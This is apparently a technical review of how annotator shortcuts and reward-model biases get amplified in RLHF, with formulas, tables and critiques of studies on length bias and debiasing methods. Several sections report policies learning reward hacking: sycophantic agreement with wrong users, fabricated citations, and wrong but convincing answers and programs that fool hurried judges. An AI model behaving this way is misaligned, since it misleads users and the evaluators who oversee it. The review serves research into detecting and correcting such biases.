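A shortcut that affects a minority of labels could affect most of a policy's responses. This amplification can happen at two stages. The reward model may favour a surface cue more strongly than the labels do, and the policy may favour it more strongly than the reward model does.

To test whether a reward model amplifies a shortcut, researchers need the annotators' choices and the model's predicted probabilities for the same pairs. To test whether policy training amplifies it, they need to know how often responses show the cue before and after training, and ideally the result of a second run with a reward model that doesn't favour the cue. Most studies provide only part of this evidence.

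### Do reward models exaggerate the labels?

A reward model can seem to amplify annotators' bias even when it predicts their choices accurately. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time, and the reward model learns to score the longer one 0.41 higher, the gap that corresponds to a 60% probability. The longer response then gets the higher score in every such pair. A researcher who counted how often the longer response scored higher would get 100% and might conclude that the model had amplified the bias.

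In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how often reward models and language-model judges preferred answers that exaggerated one of five features, such as flattery or jargon. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature and also produced a rewritten version without the exaggeration, so that side effects of rewriting would appear in both. The reward models and judges preferred the list-like version in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier one in 60.1%. Across all five features, their preference conflicted with the majority of three people in 39.4% of evaluations.

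Some of this conflict is unavoidable. If 60% of people prefer one response, a majority of three people will still pick the other response about 35% of the time (0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352), so even a model that always ranked the more popular response higher would sometimes conflict with those majorities. But we wouldn't expect such a model to conflict with people more than half of the time, as the reward models did on jargon and vagueness. On lists, the reward models conflicted with people in only about 15% of pairs, because people liked lists too. The reward models favoured flattery no more than people did.

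The four reward models in the study were trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. A model that learned this 54.4% preference exactly would still score the jargon version higher every time if nothing else differed, so these numbers don't show that the models exaggerated the preferences in the labels.

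These results fit a different error, in which the model rewards the wrong feature. Annotators may have chosen technical responses because they were also more precise. Rewriting adds the jargon without the precision, and people then tend to reject the rewritten answers while the reward models still favor them. The comparison is imperfect because the people who judged the rewritten answers did not make the Skywork labels, and language models produced part of the Skywork collection.

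A reward model that relies on the wrong feature can do little harm on ordinary response pairs but a lot during policy training. If it rewards length instead of information, for example, it will still match the labels as long as longer responses contain more information. But the policy can learn to write padding, which the reward model scores too highly. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend measuring bias on a trained policy's responses as well as on a fixed test set.

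A reward model can also learn a cue from very few labels. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every pair that contained a list from a set of comparisons based on GPT-4's ratings. They then added pairs in which a response with a list beat the same response without one. The reward model preferred the list version in 51% of test pairs before the addition and in 77.5% when the added pairs made up 0.7% of the data (at most about 500 pairs).

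This isn't amplification in the strict sense, because the list won every training pair in which only one response had a list. A few hundred labels mattered so much because they were the only ones that compared a response with a list to one without. In Chatbot Arena, the two responses differ in their use of numbered lists in nearly half of the pairs, so the same number of biased labels would have far less influence.

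### Biases in newer reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They had a language model write a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length and a wordy correct answer to each of a set of school maths questions. The wordy answers averaged 477 words and the concise ones 171. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or wordy.

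None of the five models passed this test. An older one, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance with the concise answers and usually scored the correct answer higher when it was wordy. Several newer models, by contrast, were less likely to score the correct answer higher when it was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. We therefore can't infer what a reward model's annotators did from how it scores long answers.

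All five models gave a wrong answer a higher score when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer began with these words, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Hosking and colleagues found that people also gave assertive responses higher scores, so the models may have learned this preference from annotators. But Fein and colleagues didn't compare the models with their training labels, so it's unclear whether the models reproduced the annotators' preference, amplified it or acquired it from another source.

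The team also found bias towards agreeing with the user, and sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models and to the order in which answer options appear in a text. Same-side clicking is unlikely to have caused the order effect, because a reward model scores each response without information about which side of the annotator's screen it was on.

### How policy training multiplies a gap

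Developers usually train the policy to maximise its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a weight $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

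For two responses $A$ and $B$, this means that

$$\frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi^*(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)} \times e^{(r(x,A)-r(x,B))/\beta}$$

Training therefore divides the reward gap by $\beta$ and adds the result to the log-odds. In the example where a fifth of the labels follow "choose the longer", the gap between equally good responses is 0.405. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the longer response grow by a factor of $e^{0.405/0.1}$, or about 58. A model that wrote the longer response half the time before training would write it 98% of the time afterward.

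| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Odds of the longer response multiplied by | Longer response chosen, from an even start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% |

At $\beta = 1$, the policy writes the longer response as often as the annotators chose it. Any smaller $\beta$ amplifies the preference. Zhang and colleagues used 0.1 in their DPO experiments, so the last row is plausible, although the effect of a given $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the rewards.

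Policy training amplifies differences in quality in the same way, which is usually its purpose. Suppose the longer response is worse by 0.40. With careful labels and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy would write it 2% of the time. If 20% of the labels were guesses, it would write it 4% of the time. If 20% instead followed the rule "choose the longer", the fitted gap would be +0.08 instead of −0.40, and the policy would write the worse response 70% of the time. A shared shortcut is much more dangerous than guessing during policy training because it can change the sign of the gap that training multiplies.

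These calculations assume that the reward model fits the labels exactly, that training reaches the best possible policy, and that there are only two possible responses. Real training usually stops well short of that policy, which limits the effect. The effect also depends on how often the starting model writes the longer response. If it did so only 1% of the time, the same factor of 58 would raise the share to 37%. But a real policy chooses among countless responses, including some longer than any the annotators saw, and the reward model may overrate those even more.

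### When a bias in the labels changes the policy

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia use the same formula to work out when training makes a policy agree more often with users who are wrong. They divide the starting model's possible responses into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher among the agreeing responses. If the penalty is heavy enough, comparing the two groups' average rewards gives the same answer.

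For each pair in which one response agrees and the other corrects, the share of annotators who prefer the agreeing response can be converted into log-odds. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the annotators' choices, agreeing responses get the higher average reward exactly when the average of these log-odds over all the pairs is positive.

The average can be negative even when annotators favour agreement in most pairs. Suppose they choose the agreeing response 55% of the time in 80% of pairs, but only 5% of the time in the other 20%, where the user's mistake is obvious. The average is 0.8 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 2.94 = −0.43, so light training would make the policy agree less often. The mild shortcut does no harm here because annotators' strong rejection of agreement when they notice the mistake outweighs it.

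Stronger training can reverse this result. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 95% of the agreeing responses score −1 and 5% score +2. At $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 0.72. With stronger training, at $\beta = 0.5$, it multiplies them by 2.9, because the agreeing responses that score +2 dominate the average. A developer who checked the policy after light training would see agreement fall and might not expect it to rise later.

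Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's wrong answer. For each factual question in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with the models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

Next they tested whether these gaps predict behaviour under best-of-$N$ selection, in which a language model writes $N$ responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. As $N$ grew, the selected response agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the others.

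Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so even a tiny gap can have a large effect. If all candidates are equally good and the reward model scores long ones slightly higher, the selected response will be long unless all $N$ are short. When each candidate has a 50% chance of being long, four candidates produce a long selection 94% of the time. Differences in quality weaken the effect, because a good short response can then beat a poor long one.

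These experiments support the link from reward model to behaviour, but the link from annotators to reward model remains theoretical because nobody recorded annotators' choices on these prompts. Shapira and colleagues attribute the annotators' bias to preferring supportive answers or sharing the user's mistake, not to saving effort, though the mathematics is the same whatever the cause.

### Length, from 2023 to now

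Length was one of the first surface cues that researchers traced into trained policies. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) examined a policy whose reward model was trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The policy wrote long responses of lower quality. The upvotes came from users who had chosen to read the answers, so the result provides little evidence about paid annotators.

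Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, asked whether using several reward models together would stop a policy from exploiting their errors. A policy trained against one reward model did not score higher under a second trained on the same data, so it must have been exploiting errors specific to the first. Combining several models reduced this problem but did not remove errors that all of them shared.

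*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains that as developers average more reward models, the models' independent errors cancel and the policy approaches the optimum for the average reward, which still contains any bias the models share. If a fifth of each model's training labels come from choosing the longer response, averaging ten models leaves the gap at 0.41.

Newer reward models may not push policies towards longer answers, since several of those tested by Fein and colleagues penalise wordiness. Even a bias that persists in a reward model doesn't always reach the policy. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2, a small open model, for 600 steps against one of the five reward models that penalised doubt, and the policy's expressed confidence stayed at its starting level. It could have risen, because it did when the team added a length penalty. The formula for the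 best possible policy would not have predicted this stability, which is a reason for caution about the 98% figure.

### Why a rising score proves little

Wu used best-of-N selection to test how noisy labels affect a policy's output. A language model wrote 64 candidate responses to each of 200 prompts from HH-RLHF. Wu then used reward models trained with different shares of swapped labels to select the highest-scoring candidate from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to all 64. The model trained on the original labels was used to score each selected response.

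As the number of candidates grew, the chosen candidate's score from the model used to pick among them rose at every level of corruption. With half the labels swapped, its score from the clean model didn't improve, so picking with the corrupted model was no better than picking at random.

The rising score is mathematically guaranteed, since the highest of 64 numbers can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. If scores were drawn at random from a bell curve, the best of 64 would on average be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. A developer who tracks only the reward model's own score therefore can't tell whether the policy is improving. The clean model is a better check against random errors, but it would miss any shortcut both models had learned from the original labels.

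### Approval without correctness

A policy that exploits careless judgment should become better at winning approval without becoming more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in models that either answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers, or wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and they judged output from before and after reinforcement learning.

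| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval |
|---|---|
| Story questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points |
| Story questions, human judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | +14.3 points |

Training barely changed correctness in any of the three settings, but people accepted wrong answers more often afterwards. For story questions with the reward based on Chatbot Arena votes, they approved 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% after it.

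The time limits applied to the people who judged the finished models, not to those whose choices had shaped the reward. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take an ordinary reader a quarter of an hour, so the judges had to skim. The experiment therefore shows how hurried readers respond to a trained policy, but not whether hurried labels would have produced that policy.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The program had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model's input did not include the story at all. As a result, the policy could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to make its answers sound correct.

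Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults for the reward based on Chatbot Arena votes and switched to a newer language model with room for the full story. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no sign that the policy was exploiting the reward model. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. This is good evidence that the original experiment overstates the problem, at least for story questions. It also suggests that a policy is less likely to learn to mislead when it can earn reward by being correct.

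### Biases that don't start with a shortcut

Many individual shortcuts never reach the policy because they cancel out across annotators, and policy training can amplify only what remains. If 10% of annotators always choose the longer response and another 10% always choose the shorter one, the longer of two equally good responses wins half of the time and the fitted reward gap between them is 0. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same point about strain on annotators, which has an effect on the labels that averages out if it is independent and has no common direction.

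A reward model's bias may also come from the language model it is built on rather than from annotators. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models trained on the same preference data but built on different language models, Llama and Gemma. The reward models still differed in the values they favoured, and the researchers traced the differences to probabilities in the original language models. They studied values rather than length or tone, but a reward model could inherit biases about those too. Wu's model trained on pure noise is a likely example, since its scores still followed length to some extent.

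The responses that annotators see may be another source of bias. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) shows that annotators who simply choose the better response will teach the reward model a bias if the better responses happen to share an irrelevant feature.

A similar correlation may explain a result from Zhang and colleagues, who trained Llama 3 with DPO, using reward models with and without the added format labels to rank its responses. Bold text and lists became more common with all of the reward models, including the one trained on no pairs containing either format. That model preferred lists in only 51% of test pairs, which is close to chance. If Llama's better responses tended to contain lists, selecting for quality would have made lists more common even without a preference for the format. A developer who saw this increase might wrongly attribute it to the annotators.

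### Following a shortcut all the way to a policy

None of these studies measured a shortcut in annotators, trained a reward model on their labels and then looked for the shortcut's effect in a policy. Wen and colleagues came closest with a programming task. In their pilot study, people judged a program by running an average of 2.4 simple tests, none with large or complicated inputs. They based the reward on this habit, giving the policy full marks for passing the two simplest tests available. The reward's correlation with people's judgments was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's judgments.

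After training, the policy's wrong programs often passed every test that the human judges wrote, and the share of wrong programs that the judges accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The programs also became harder to read, which left the judges more dependent on their tests. We would expect these results if a policy learned to exploit a shortcut. But Wen and colleagues wrote the shortcut into the reward, so the experiment leaves out the labels and the reward model. Chandna and colleagues add that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

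A preference for familiar text links real annotators to policies. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that annotators tend to favour responses to which the starting model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Familiar wording is easier to read, so favouring it may be a form of satisficing, though annotators may also like it for its own sake.

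Even a slight preference of this kind could make a policy less varied. Suppose the starting model writes one response twice as often as another, and annotators choose the more common one 52% of the time. The reward gap is then about 0.08, which roughly doubles the odds when $\beta = 0.1$, so the policy would write the common response about four times as often as the other. This is a prediction from the formula, and other parts of training also affect variety.

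Fabricated citations seem to be another result of annotators not checking sources. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared language models before and after post-training and found that the share of citations that were fabricated rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model using only surface features of the citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. It preferred the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

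An annotator who counted sources without opening them would make the same choice, but no annotators took part in the study. The later models invented sources far more often when the prompt asked for citations, so they may have done it simply because they had learned to follow instructions. Naboulsi concludes that the reward possibly causes fake citations, and that proving this would require changing the reward during training.

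## Reducing shortcuts and correcting for them

Developers can redesign the task so that annotators take fewer shortcuts, or correct for shortcuts after collecting the labels. Correcting afterward doesn't depend on annotators' cooperation, but developers have to assume something about which choices were shortcuts.

### Changing the task

Randomising the positions of the two responses takes almost no effort and turns an order effect into noise. Most other changes to the task take up annotators' time.

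One such change is to ask a single question per screen. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) tested this on labels for tweets, not preference labels. The researchers randomly assigned 917 crowdworkers to five layouts of a task that asked whether a tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. Each of 3,000 tweets received three labels under each layout. The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model, separately on the labels from each layout and tested it on other tweets, using labels from all five. The accuracy figures give equal weight to tweets with and without the label.

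| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
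| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

Workers flagged the fewest tweets when both questions shared a screen. Satisficing would explain this, because someone who has ticked one box can move on without considering the other. Models trained on the one-screen labels were the worst at recognising offensive language, even when Kern and colleagues tested them on one-screen labels. For hate speech, the layout made no clear difference to model performance.

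When workers went through all the tweets twice, they flagged fewer for whichever category they looked for second. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have lowered the quality of the second batch of labels.

The direction of the effect is hard to predict. In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues describe, annotators flagged offensive language in 40% of tweets when the questions shared a screen and in 34–35% when they didn't. Neither experiment had an answer key, so we can't tell which layout produced more accurate labels.

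A developer could similarly ask annotators on separate screens which response is more accurate and which is clearer. But rereading a pair of responses totaling a thousand words takes about four minutes, compared with seconds for a tweet, so annotators would probably answer the later questions from memory. Wu and Aji found no significant improvement when crowdworkers rated several qualities separately.

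The case for other changes to the task rests mostly on indirect evidence:

- **Shorter responses** leave annotators less to skip, but the reward model will also have to score long ones.
- **Highlighting** the passages where two responses differ would save reading time, but it may also steer the choice. Schroeder and colleagues' workers accepted many more of GPT-4's suggested tags when the page highlighted them.
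- **Breaks** probably matter little in a short session, since surveys found little fatigue in the first 15 to 30 choices. Those surveys can't tell us about a full day of annotation.
- **Prompts to slow down**, or a button that stays locked until there has been time to read, would prevent the fastest clicks. Annotators can still wait without reading.
- **Required reasons** may come too late to affect the choice, since some of Wu's participants gave specific reasons for a response they had rejected. Wu suggests making annotators state their criteria before they choose, but didn't test this.

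### Teaching annotators what to judge

The question "Which response is better?" leaves annotators to decide what "better" means, and they may skip that work. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether training people or asking them a more specific question would make them apply a particular standard.

Participants compared two short paths that a vehicle took on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching its goal. People could judge a path by the points it earned or by how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. A path on which the vehicle picks up a coin while driving away from the goal may win by the first standard and lose by the second. An algorithm that learns from the choices has to assume that people used one of these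 standards.

| Change | Group size | Choices moved towards points earned | Choices moved towards quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant number for each path | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people in one game, then use another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Slightly | Slightly, not statistically significant |

The control group answered the question "Which path do you prefer?", while other groups were asked which path "has better immediate outcomes" or "reflects better decision-making". In a version of the game that involved chance, a third wording significantly shifted people's answers towards a standard it wasn't meant to promote.

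Training people to judge by the quality of decisions didn't carry over to a second game. These participants reported more trouble focusing than those who had learned to add up points, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the training had tired them. The training may also have had less to change, because untrained people already tended to judge this way.

In most of the experiments, the algorithm learned a better reward function from the changed choices. But when people had trained to add up points in the same game, it learned a worse one, even though their choices followed the assumed standard more closely.

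The experiments don't show that training reduces satisficing, because the team excluded participants who seemed inattentive or didn't understand the task. The team also used small groups and a game with explicit points. The experiments do suggest a trade-off for annotation guidelines. Detailed instructions can make annotators' standards more uniform, but satisficing theory predicts more shortcuts if the instructions take a lot of effort to follow.

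### Removing annotators

A developer can drop or give less weight to the labels of annotators who fail quality checks. In PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that leaving out the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They also report a 13-point shift in the average rating, but this is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of annotators. Leaving out the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

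The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Removing the less consistent annotators corrects an error if they were guessing, but it discards their opinion if they were more tolerant of risky prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting annotators this way improves reward models.

A strict filter would also exclude many ordinary annotators. The median PRISM annotator gave inconsistent scores to 56% of the similar pairs they had rated, and the median PluriHarms annotator to 37%. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend handling inconsistency according to its cause, for example by dropping non-attitudes but fixing the form if people misread it. To do this, developers need to know the cause, which they can rarely tell from the scores alone.

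Filtering can lose more information than it saves. If a share $e$ of annotators guess, the labels of $n$ annotators carry as much information about close pairs as those of $n(1-e)^2$ honest ones. With 100 guessers among 1,000 annotators, that is 810 honest annotators. A filter that removes 94 guessers and 2 honest annotators raises the figure to about 892. When honest annotators are less consistent, the same filter might remove 94 guessers and 420 honest annotators, which lowers the figure to about 474. The fitted gaps would then shrink less than without the filter, but the estimates would be much noisier.

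Filtering by agreement can remove annotators who honestly hold a minority preference before it removes those who guess. For example, if four fifths of annotators choose the more detailed response 70% of the time, and the rest, who prefer brevity, choose it 30% of the time, the minority will agree with other annotators less often than someone guessing at random would.

| Annotator | Average agreement with the others |
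|---|---|
| Prefers detail | 54.8% |
| Guesses | 50.0% |
| Prefers brevity | 45.2% |

If the developer removes all annotators who prefer brevity, the remaining annotators choose the more detailed response 70% of the time instead of 62%, and the fitted reward advantage of detailed responses rises from 0.49 to 0.85. Agreement among annotators also improves, so the filter would seem to have worked.

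### Weighting annotators by reliability

Instead of removing people, a developer can estimate how reliable each one is while fitting the scores. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model treats all annotators alike, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed an extension known as crowd Bradley–Terry. It gives annotator $k$ a reliability $\eta_k$ between 0 and 1:

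$$P_k(A \succ B) = \eta_k\,\sigma(d) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(-d)$$

Here $d$ is the reward gap between $A$ and $B$. An annotator with $\eta_k = 1$ follows the ordinary model, one with $\eta_k = 0.5$ guesses, and one with $\eta_k = 0$ follows the reverse of the true preferences.

Fitting the model means finding the scores and annotator reliabilities that together make the recorded choices most probable. One way is to start with provisional scores and estimate each annotator's reliability from how well their choices match them. The scores are then re-estimated, with reliable annotators given more influence, and the two steps repeat until the estimates barely change.

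Someone who guesses on half the pairs has a reliability of 0.75. On close pairs, each of their labels carries a quarter of the information in a careful label, since $(2 \times 0.75 - 1)^2 = 0.25$. Labels from someone who guesses on every pair have no influence.

Scores can become extreme when the model has few comparisons. As a safeguard, *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) describes adding a fictional item that beats every real item once and loses to each once. A related method estimates a separate choice scale for each annotator, and *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) explains that it gives little weight to annotators with a very small scale.

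The choices alone can't show whether most annotators are reliable, because reversing the sign of every score and replacing each $\eta_k$ with $1 - \eta_k$ leaves the probabilities of those choices unchanged. The developer has to assume that most annotators choose the better response more often than the worse one. The method in *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) can include this assumption as a prior on each annotator's reliability, which it updates as comparisons come in.

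Reliability in these models means agreement with the fitted scores, so annotators who take a widely shared shortcut will look reliable and gain influence.

The models also work best when annotators compare the same items many times. In preference data, a response often appears in only one pair, so the developer has to rely on a reward model to connect pairs.

### Estimating each annotator's bias

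A reliability term treats an annotator's errors as if they favoured no particular feature. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) instead estimates how strongly each annotator leans towards a given feature. It extends DPO, which trains the policy directly on the labels.

The developer first declares a feature that a program can detect, such as being much longer than the other response. Let $\delta$ be 1 for a response with the feature and 0 for one without it. Annotator $k$ has a bias $\theta_k$, which works much like the position term $g$:

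$$P_k(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B) + \theta_k(\delta_A - \delta_B)\big)$$

Training adjusts the biases at the same time as the policy, which determines the rewards. DPO gives a label more weight when the current rewards make that label less likely. Suppose an annotator has a bias of 1 towards long responses, and the policy's rewards for a long and a short response are equal. DPO gives the label a weight of 0.5 whichever response the annotator picks. BA-DPO gives it 0.27 if they pick the long one, because their bias already explains much of that choice, and 0.73 if they pick the short one. If both responses are long, or neither is, the bias doesn't affect the weight. After training, the developer keeps the policy and discards the biases.

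Ferrara and colleagues proved that, when annotators' pairs overlap enough, the labels determine how much one annotator's bias differs from another's, but not the average bias. Raising every $\theta_k$ by 0.4 and lowering the reward for long responses by 0.4 leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The method therefore can't distinguish a shortcut from a taste if all annotators share it. The developer has to decide how common the feature should be, by keeping the starting model's rate or setting a target. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that a small set of labels from annotators known to be unbiased could settle the question instead.

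The first test of BA-DPO used simulated annotators with known biases. Each response ended with a signature, and the annotators tended to favour women's names and names common among Black Americans. The starting models used each kind of name about half the time. Ordinary DPO raised these rates to 96–99%, and BA-DPO removed 81–95% of the increase without lowering the responses' quality scores.

The second test used MultiPref's real annotators, who preferred the longer response about 73% of the time when it had at least one and a half times as many words as the other. These are the results for the smaller of the two main models:

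| Training | Average length in tokens | Held-out gap |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 289 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.13 |
| BA-DPO, one bias for everyone | 341 | 0.02 |
| BA-DPO, one bias per annotator | 335 | 0.00 |
| R-DPO, a length penalty | 311 | −0.04 |
| SamPO, another length correction | 421 | 0.09 |

The held-out gap measures how much more accurately the policy's implied rewards predict annotators' choices on new pairs when one response is much longer than the other. BA-DPO removed about half of the added length and nearly all of the gap. R-DPO shortened responses more, but its negative gap suggests that it overcorrected. A gap of zero doesn't prove that a method removed only shortcuts, because removing a real preference for detail would have the same effect. We also can't tell how shortening the responses affected their quality, because the reward model that judged them gives longer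 responses higher scores.

Estimating a bias for each annotator requires annotator identifiers, and MultiPref is one of the few public preference datasets that include them. But using one bias for everyone produced almost the same policy as using separate ones. The policy has no information about who will judge a response, so it can learn only the bias that annotators share.

Annotator identifiers are still useful for finding out who is biased. Ferrara and colleagues planted biases in the simulation, and the estimated biases had correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with the planted ones. The researchers suggest flagging biased annotators while a project is running, and recommend treating the estimates as personal data.

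BA-DPO corrects only for the features the developer declares. When Ferrara and colleagues declared just one of the two kinds of name, the policy kept its bias towards the other.

### Correcting the reward

After training a reward model on the labels, a developer can still try to correct its scores. The simplest method is to subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth and colleagues tried this while training Llama 3.2 and ran each setting four times.

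| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, but the policy's confidence became a worse guide to whether its answers were right. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed without the penalty, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the effect.

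Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because correcting for one surface cue pushes the policy towards another. Expressions of doubt lengthen an answer, and reward models often score them poorly, so dropping them is an easy way to shorten it. Accuracy may fall because a policy trained to be brief also leaves out reasoning that would have led it to the right answer.

Ferrara and colleagues saw a similar substitution with R-DPO. At its published strength, the penalty cut answers to 138 tokens, but the share of answers with Markdown formatting rose from 58% to 70%.

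A correction can also look successful on a fixed set of responses but fail when the reward model compares answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. Across five reward models, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled the responses to all prompts. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the corrected models tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original length bias.

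A review of 30 published works on reducing such biases found that none reported enough evidence to prove it had removed the bias it targeted without creating another problem.

| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality of the policy's output improved, but the work didn't track other biases as well | 12 |
| No measurement of the change in the policy's true quality | 13 |

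Some of these methods may work well despite the missing evidence. But Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score on a fixed set of responses can show whether a correction works, even if the true quality of every response is known. The same corrected reward model can improve one starting model and harm another. They recommend using the corrected rewards to train, or to select responses from, at least two different models. The developer should then measure correctness, length, confidence and agreement with the user. These tests still can't rule out that a cue the developer didn't measure is substituting for quality.

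Newer methods target several cues at once. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) looked for neurons in a reward model whose activity follows one of five cues, such as length or bold text. Their method, CIRM, fixes those neurons at their typical values. The table shows how often one reward model scored the better response higher. The better response has the more elaborate style in the easy pairs and the plainer one in the hard pairs.

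| Correction | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Subtracting the length trend | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Subtracting the length trend seems to have replaced a bias for elaborate responses with one against them. CIRM avoided this but hardly changed this model's results.

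Results on hard pairs alone can therefore be misleading. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) adjusted the last layer of five reward models, choosing which cues to correct for each dataset. Average accuracy rose by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three benchmarks. But one benchmark consists of hard pairs, and another of pairs in which style conflicts with people's preferences, so overcorrecting would also raise scores on those two. Their tests on policies are better evidence. When they trained two language models with one of the edited reward models, the responses became less wordy and agreed less readily with users, while an AI judge rated their quality about the same. Those ratings did not cover confidence, which had increased in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

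### Replacing annotators with AI judges

A language model can compare thousands of pairs without getting tired, but its choices can still depend on the order of the responses. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four AI judges compared summaries of 200 science articles. Each judge compared every pair in both orders and had to pick a winner. The choice changed with the order in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the page layout.

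The worst case was almost entirely an order effect. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary both times in 52% of pairs and the second both times in only 1%. When the article came at the end, the model more often favoured the second summary. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, judges leaned towards the summary next to the article.

Zarei and colleagues had already adjusted the summaries to similar lengths. Before the adjustment, the longer summary won 74% of the pairs that had a winner, and afterwards it won 57%. Developers could also match lengths for human annotators, but the labels would then provide little information about how long a response should be.

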